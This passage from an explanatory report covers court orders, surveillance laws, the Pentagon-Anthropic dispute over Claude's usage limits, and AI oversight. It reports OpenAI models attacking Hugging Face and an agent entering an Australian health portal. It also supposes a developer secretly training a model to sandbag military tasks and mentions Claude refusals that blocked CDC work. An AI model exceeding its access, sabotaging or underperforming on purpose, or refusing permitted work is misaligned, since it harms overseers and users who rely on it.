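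Three days later, Wang turned down OpenAI's first request to reconsider. At a hearing on 27 May she stressed that the order was not permanent and that the data would stay out of public view, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible for some users, but it justifies keeping a sample of deleted chats better than it justifies keeping all of them.

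OpenAI's complaint about the order's breadth was fair, but courts routinely expect a company to stop destroying possible evidence once someone sues it. OpenAI might have avoided the broader order by offering in January to keep a limited, anonymised set of chat logs.

### Why some customers were exempt

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also covered most customers of the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, were exempt. API customers were also exempt if they had a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers.

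Zero Data Retention gave customers stronger protection than the Enterprise exemption did, because it left OpenAI with nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI does store Enterprise chats. Wang confirmed at the May hearing that her order left them out, but a judge in another case could include them.

A deletion setting is a company's promise to delete data it already has, and a court can suspend that promise. Never storing the data is much safer, but it doesn't rule out a court order to start. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start preserving visitor records that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory. A court could conceivably order an AI company to start logging conversations too, but the company would have to change how its service works, and the order could not recover earlier conversations.

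OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI return to its usual deletion practices, except for accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains the news organisations had chosen. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, apart from data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could access.

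That limit is a sensible precaution against curious employees. But the store exists only because of the order, and it has the same weakness as Microsoft's collection of recovery keys.

### Twenty million chats for the other side's lawyers

The news organisations also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had retained in the ordinary way. OpenAI says they first asked for 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million, as Lee (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. OpenAI then offered instead to search the sample itself and hand over only relevant conversations.

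On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT reproduced news articles. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant to that claim. The news organisations reasonably replied that they also needed the chats without copying, to measure how often copying happened. If OpenAI had produced only the chats it found relevant, the organisations would also have had to trust its search.

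Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes his reasoning. The court had reduced tens of billions of chats to a sample, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the lawyers could do with the rest. Stein saw no duty to choose the least intrusive method. OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case, but Stein distinguished people whom police had secretly recorded from users who had voluntarily typed their words into ChatGPT.

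The distinction is sound but limited. Most ChatGPT users presumably did not expect a newspaper's lawyers to read their chats, and removing names cannot fully anonymise a chat in which someone describes an unusual illness and the small town where they live. OpenAI says it complied, masked private information and prevented the lawyers from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

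In a July motion, the news organisations accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They also say it removed so much from the 20 million chats that the sample was unusable. They want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). In August it told the court that it had not broken the preservation order, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026).

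If the allegation is true, OpenAI told its users that a court was forcing it to keep their deleted chats while it was still deleting some of them. Outsiders could not have checked whether it was deleting any. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of early November, the court had not yet decided the main question of whether copyright law permits training on the articles as fair use.

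Another case shows that stored chats can become public. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed an account attributed to her in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police, and the province is now suing the company. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of her ChatGPT conversations to be placed on the public record, despite OpenAI's objections, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The judge allowed the parties to black out one name and any instructions for making weapons. Her decision concerned one user whose chats were central to the lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to the 20 million chats.

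### Three laws that can require help in secret

OpenAI could publish Wang's order, appeal against it and criticise The New York Times by name. National security laws leave a company with far fewer ways to respond. The table compares the main rules in the American, Australian and Chinese laws.

| | Section 702, United States | Assistance and Access Act, Australia | National Intelligence Law, China |
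|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be ordered | Communications and cloud companies and, since 2024, many others with access to their equipment | Providers of communications equipment, software or online services used in Australia | All organisations and citizens |
| To do what | Give the help needed to collect the communications of foreigners abroad | Use an existing ability to help, or build a new one | "Support, assist and cooperate" with intelligence work |
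| Who approves | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence; a special court approves the programme each year | An agency head or, for a new ability, the Attorney-General and the communications minister | No court; the law leaves most approvals to the agencies |
| Who may be told | People needed to carry out the order, and lawyers cleared to handle it | People needed to carry out the order, lawyers and oversight bodies | The law requires secrecy and lists no exceptions for staff or lawyers |
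| How to object | Ask the special court to change or cancel the order, then appeal | Ask for an expert assessment of a new ability, or ask a court to review the decision | Report an agency that exceeds its powers to a higher authority |

### Section 702 and data-centre operators

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. Officials must have a foreign intelligence purpose and may not target Americans, although they do collect Americans' messages to the people they target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling data but does not approve each target, so companies receive orders, called directives, without a judge having considered the individual targets.

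Originally, the law mainly covered companies with access to the communications themselves. In 2022 the court ruled that one company fell outside the definition, and the appeals court agreed the following year. The published rulings hid what the company did, but The New York Times reported that it ran a data centre.

Congress responded in April 2024 by adding service providers with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities such as libraries. A data-centre landlord that rents out space and power seems to fit the new wording even if it cannot read anything on its tenants' machines. The definition also includes a provider's employees and "custodians", so the government could in principle direct a demand at a technician with a key to the server room.

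The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case. The promise was welcome, but a later administration can drop it, and the department did not tell the public exactly which type it meant. Senators tried to write the limit into law, but Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The government's supporters argue that cloud computing had opened a gap that foreign spies could exploit. If so, Congress could have closed it without covering nearly everyone who looks after a server.

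The 2024 act set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Even if it is not renewed, some companies could still have to obey directives after that date, because the court's yearly approvals, and the directives that depend on them, stay in force until they run out. If the court approved the programme earlier in 2026, for example, a directive could still bind a company that December.

A company can challenge a directive, but doing so is expensive. Yahoo tried in 2007 and 2008 under the law that preceded Section 702. The government asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day if Yahoo refused to comply, and Yahoo lost the case. The court left out the company's name when it published its decision in 2009.

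Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple among the companies supplying data under Section 702. All of them now offer AI services, but nobody has publicly confirmed a directive covering conversations with an AI model. The law would probably allow one if the user was a foreigner abroad, since the provider stores and processes messages much as an email company does. Model weights aren't anyone's communications, so a government that wanted them would have to try another law, such as the Defense Production Act.

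### Australia and the individual engineer

Australia's 2018 act gives agencies three ways to get help from a provider. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice is compulsory, but only covers things the provider can already do. A technical capability notice, like Britain's notice to Apple, can make the provider build something new. Before issuing a capability notice, the government normally has to consult the provider for 28 days, and the provider can have a technical expert and a former judge assess the plan.

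No judge has to approve any of the three. Agencies still need a warrant to read messages if they would have needed one before. A notice must not create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, but the act allows weaknesses aimed at a particular person. Engineers objected that the two kinds of weakness can be hard to separate, because a tool built for one phone or account often works on the rest.

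The act extends to foreign companies whose online services have users in Australia. This seems to include companies that run AI chatbots and many of those that supply the chatbots' software.

Because the act says that a provider can be a "person", many programmers feared that police would order an engineer to plant a backdoor without telling her employer. The government answered that it would serve notices on companies, not on employees doing their jobs. That is the more natural reading, since the act is about people who provide services, and an employee normally works for the provider. But a self-employed developer can receive a notice. In 2020 James Renwick, then Australia's independent monitor of national security laws, recommended rewriting the definition to exclude employees explicitly. His advice suggests that the definition was ambiguous, even if police were unlikely to secretly order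 an employee to plant a backdoor.

The secrecy rules bind employees more clearly. An employee who reveals a notice without permission can face up to five years in prison. She may discuss it with a lawyer, an oversight body and colleagues whose help she needs to comply. The provider may publish how many requests and notices it received over a period of at least six months, but no details about them.

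In the act's first reporting year, police agencies disclosed seven voluntary requests and no compulsory notices. These figures leave out the intelligence agencies, whose use of the act is secret. They are also a poor measure of pressure, because a company may agree to a voluntary request when it knows a compulsory notice could follow. No notice to an AI developer is publicly known.

### How far China's law compels

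Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Anyone who obstructs the work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

American officials often describe this as a duty to spy whenever Beijing asks. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, disputed that in 2018 with an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the law gave agencies no power to force equipment makers to plant backdoors. The firm cited the phrase "in accordance with law" and another article that protects the rights of individuals and organisations.

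Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that a company's legal rights matter little if it cannot expect a court to defend them against the state. Jeremy Daum, who translates and studies Chinese law at Yale, has also argued that people make too much of Article 7. He finds the wording vaguer than its critics suggest, but thinks the lack of effective limits on the Chinese state matters more than any one statute.

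Clarke and Daum are more persuasive than either Huawei's lawyers or the politicians who quote only Article 7. The text does not clearly say that refusing a request counts as obstruction, or that the duty applies to a Chinese citizen working in California. But an executive in Hangzhou who receives such a request has to consider her licences, her investors and her own safety, and she has no independent court to turn to. For these reasons, repealing the law would not make her much freer to refuse.

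The uncertainty also makes the law weak evidence against Chinese citizens who work abroad. The law shows that their government claims a right to their help, but not that it has asked for it or that they have agreed to give it.

Among AI companies, the best-known concern is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose privacy policy says it stores users' data in China. An intelligence agency needs no order to get the weights of its main models, which are public, but users' chats would interest it far more. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance authorities, but offered no public proof and did not show that anyone had used the 2017 law. Chinese agencies publish no figures on their use of the law, so the lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring than it would be in Australia.

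### Staff who cannot say why

Secret orders can weaken separation of duties. Suppose an engineer asks a colleague to approve an unusual copy of a customer's chats and says she is legally forbidden to explain why. She may be telling the truth, but she may also be stealing the data or have been shown a forged order. If her colleague approves the request anyway, that approval adds very little protection.

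A company could send every such order to a few named lawyers before anyone acts on it. The lawyers would confirm it with the issuing agency, using contact details they had found themselves. They would then tell the colleague only that they had verified a lawful order and what kind of access it allowed. The Australian act should allow this, since it lets providers share information to get legal advice and to comply. It would be riskier in China, where the lawyers are subject to the same demands as the engineer.

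The procedure also gives the company a chance to object before the data leaves. An engineer who receives a frightening letter at home probably won't know that she can challenge it, and an impostor would have good reason to tell her that she can't call a lawyer.

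## The US government's pressure on Anthropic to drop its usage limits

A government may want an AI company's service more than its keys or its data. In late 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic it wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions. The department threatened Anthropic in a meeting rather than using a secret order, carried out one of the threats on social media, and then defended itself in two courts, which have so far reached opposite results.

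### From a $200 million agreement to a deadline

The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a national security version with looser rules than the commercial one. Its rules permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. With these limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

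That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal weapons. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

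On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its usage limits. If it refused, he said he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without those limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

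At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then ordered the label and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a contractor that makes aircraft parts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

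On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day the formal letters reached Anthropic, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

This pressure falls somewhere between coercion and legal compulsion. Nobody ordered Anthropic to provide a service, but refusing would be expensive. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stayed in place.

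### What the Defense Production Act permits

Hegseth is not publicly known to have carried out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act. The act dates from 1950, and Congress has to renew most of its powers periodically. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before its other orders, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to a year. The Pentagon routinely uses the act to put priority ratings on orders for ordinary military supplies. In March 2020, Trump invoked it to have General Motors make ventilators, though the company was already preparing to do so.

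How far the act could apply to an AI developer depends on what the government asks for. The government's case is strongest for ordering Anthropic to keep supplying a model it already sells, because the act covers services as well as goods.

The outcome of an order to supply the same model without the two usage limits is harder to predict. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that the limits were such terms because they had applied to the Pentagon from the start. The government could reply that the president's power to allocate services includes setting the conditions.

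The government's case would be weakest if it tried to make Anthropic train a different model. The same rules let a company refuse an order for a product it does not supply, and a Claude retrained to remove its refusals might count as such a product. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates its right to free speech, as Apple argued about being made to write software in the San Bernardino case. No court has ruled on these questions for an AI model, so there is some reason to doubt confident predictions from either side.

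Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are not quite that inconsistent, since a department can depend on a product and distrust its maker. But a department with that worry would normally try to secure its supply, and would have little reason to stop unrelated contractors from buying a chatbot.

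### What Anthropic could and could not control

Lin found that the two limits were contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

The company also had no access to a model after delivery. It could not change the model or shut it down, and the model did not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic had to train a new one. The department and outside cloud providers tested the new model before anyone used it, and the department decided when to switch.

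This evidence came mostly from Anthropic's own executives, not from an independent audit, but the government had strong reason to challenge it and did not. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and he repeated this in a court declaration on 17 March. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

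The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might train unwanted behaviour into a future version of Claude. Any developer could do this with its own model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

Claude's behavior depended on Anthropic's training as well as on contract terms, and some of that training applies to Claude Gov. A trained refusal is built into the model's weights, so it works without any connection to the company. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody showed that the refusals were malicious, but they gave the government an example of Anthropic's choices interfering with official work.

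### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, noting in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the department had never before applied the label to an American company. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising the department in public and had not given the company a chance to respond first.

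Lin also found that the department had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. This was a failure of separation of duties, because the official who was trying to get Anthropic to agree also decided how dangerous the company was.

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the second label while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

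The majority relied on the second law's broader wording. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) compares the two laws. The table shows how the two rulings differ.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
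| Anthropic's restrictions | Openly stated contract terms are not sabotage | Training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it |
| Government's motive | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Procedures the department skipped | Part of what made the label unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | Label and wider bans blocked | Exclusion from defence work upheld |

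Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's lack of access after delivery did not help its case, because its training could still constrain the department, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

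Katsas's reading fits the word "manipulate", but it is broad. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is manipulation, a model that refuses to help design a nerve agent is also a potential supply-chain risk, and a supplier's main protection against exclusion is the defence secretary's judgment about whether it is necessary.

The difference in wording explains why one label could be rejected in court and the other left in place, but it doesn't explain the disagreement about motive. The same officials issued both labels on the same day after the same argument, yet Lin found that they were punishing speech and the D.C. Circuit found that they were not.

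For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies can still use it, and so can contractors for unrelated business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

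Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance. That position is hard to defend, because the dispute is over whether ordinary safety training can get an AI company excluded from defence work. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

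### Elected authority and trust

The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can enforce the laws that Congress writes, but nobody elected Amodei. If a private company can rule out a lawful operation because it dislikes the purpose, it has power over national defence without having to answer for the result. The military also buys from thousands of suppliers, and it would struggle to plan if each had its own rules about which wars are acceptable.

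For example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, an officer facing an attack might have had to reach an executive in San Francisco before using a tool. Even a well-meaning executive would be badly placed to decide, with little time and probably without the classified information.

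The argument about trust is also stronger than Lin's ruling suggests. The department cannot tell from a model's weights how it will behave, and testing can miss behaviour that appears only in situations nobody thought to try. A developer with firm moral views about warfare might train a future model to underperform on military tasks, perhaps without telling anyone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a related point for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

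Anthropic replies that it was describing the limits of its product, not trying to command anyone. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations. An Anthropic executive once questioned a contractor about how the military was using Claude, but before the label was applied, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The executive branch usually decides first what the law allows, sometimes in secret, and Congress may take years to pass laws on a new technology. If AI can combine millions of legally obtained records into a detailed picture of someone's life, there may be no law against it simply because nobody expected it to be possible.

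Both sides agreed that the department could stop buying Claude. The argument from elected authority fully justifies that, but not trying to drive away the company's other customers, and Hegseth's lawyers conceded that he had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. The trust argument supports carefully testing every supplier's models, but it gives little reason to single out Anthropic, since a company planning secret sabotage would presumably have signed the contract.

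### A switch in the vendor's hands

If an agency used Claude Gov to search Americans' location records in bulk, Anthropic would not see the searches and would probably learn of them only through a leak. It could then sue for breach of contract, but much of the evidence might be classified. The contract would still help, because a government lawyer or analyst who objected could point to a written rule. But the contract depends on people inside the government being willing to follow that rule or report a breach.

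Training the model to refuse forbidden tasks would work without Anthropic monitoring how it is used. But a model often cannot determine whose records it is processing or whether a human will approve a strike. A user could also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such training can also make a supplier a risk.

Anthropic could instead keep the ability to shut the model off. For example, it could deliver the weights encrypted, on hardware that runs them only with a licence Anthropic has signed in the last 30 days. If Anthropic discovered a forbidden use on day three, it could refuse to renew the licence, but the model would keep running for another 27 days. A 24-hour licence would stop the misuse much sooner. But it would also let Anthropic disable a military system within about a day, and a broken network connection could do the same by accident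 by preventing a renewal.

To use the switch sensibly, Anthropic would need to know what the department was doing with Claude, and the department would have good reasons not to tell it. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to disable the system could also threaten or recruit the people who controlled the signing key. Anthropic could divide the key under a threshold scheme, but its employees all work for the same company, and the Pentagon would be very unlikely to accept key holders in other countries.

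The switch could also make Anthropic easier to compel. A company can object that retraining a model means making a product it doesn't sell, but it would already be renewing the licence every month. An order under the Defense Production Act to keep renewing it would therefore be simpler to write and harder to resist. The department would also have the hardware in its own buildings, where its engineers could try to break the lock.

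For a military customer, a shut-off switch held by the vendor therefore seems worse than a contract backed by records that someone outside the chain of command can inspect. Such a switch would also have damaged Anthropic's defence in California. Lin could dismiss the main concern in the memo, that the company would turn Claude off during an operation, because Anthropic had no way to do it.

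## Outside oversight of AI companies: regulators, auditors, staff and the press

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. The public learned of the emails only after the attack, from a New York Times investigation.

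### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Some staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and employees took such concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, according to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He showed it to some board members after an outsider broke into the company's internal messages. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

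Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests new models. Employees often modified them for their own work, and nobody consistently checked the changes. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Outsiders who found flaws also had trouble being heard. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some internal systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's ChatGPT history on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report made no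 progress in the official system until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously and acted immediately on the researchers' findings, though it recognises "a need to move faster". In August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

Much of this comes from anonymous employees, and the Times is suing OpenAI, as its article discloses. Executives at a large company also receive many warnings that turn out to be wrong. But the Times saw the emails about monitoring, and the weakness they described was close to what went wrong in July.

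### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's agreement and had brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the logs.

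In September a news site published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

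OpenAI's research leaders said they had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had made public. They said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman added that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Korbak says he was told verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job."

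Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and the vanished messages cannot be used to clear them. The company had a legitimate interest in private channels, since a real spy would also prefer an app that deletes its messages. But Korbak's job required him to talk to an investigator, and he is now asking companies for clear rules on how staff may do that.

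A colleague who reads both accounts cannot tell which conversation with METR would get her fired, and that uncertainty alone could discourage staff from talking to auditors. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A company could reduce that fear by giving staff and auditors an approved channel in which the auditor keeps its own copy of every message. It could also have a board committee review any dismissal that involves contact with an auditor, so that the managers under investigation do not decide alone.

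### Officials who heard late

The July breach brought scrutiny from local, state and federal officials, including the White House. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also confirmed that it is investigating several AI companies, but that investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

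Some officials complained that they had learned of incidents too late. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Australian officials, an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics portal in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took "way too long to inform the Government". Officials can do little with a subpoena if they don't know an incident has happened, so much of the new law on AI concerns what developers must report.

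### Powers in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, request access to a model and its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provisions on models do not mention unannounced inspections.

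Delaney and colleagues set out the more specific duties that developers take on when they sign the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including models that sabotage work or copy themselves out of the company. They must also describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers a model that a company uses only internally.

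California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on what developers write about themselves. They must publish a safety plan, with redactions where necessary, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law counts the theft of model weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could lose its best model to a foreign state without having to file an incident report with California.

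California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety plan, far less than the $200 million agreement that Anthropic put at risk by refusing the Pentagon. A vague plan is also hard to violate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' plans against 65 criteria based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly, but California enforces those same commitments.

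SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The law gives less protection to an employee who goes straight to a newspaper. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

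New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with much the same text as SB 53. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The audits will be a stronger check than a company's own report if the auditor can choose what to examine, but companies will have time to prepare for them.

### An accord without instructions

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not specify how to carry it out, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

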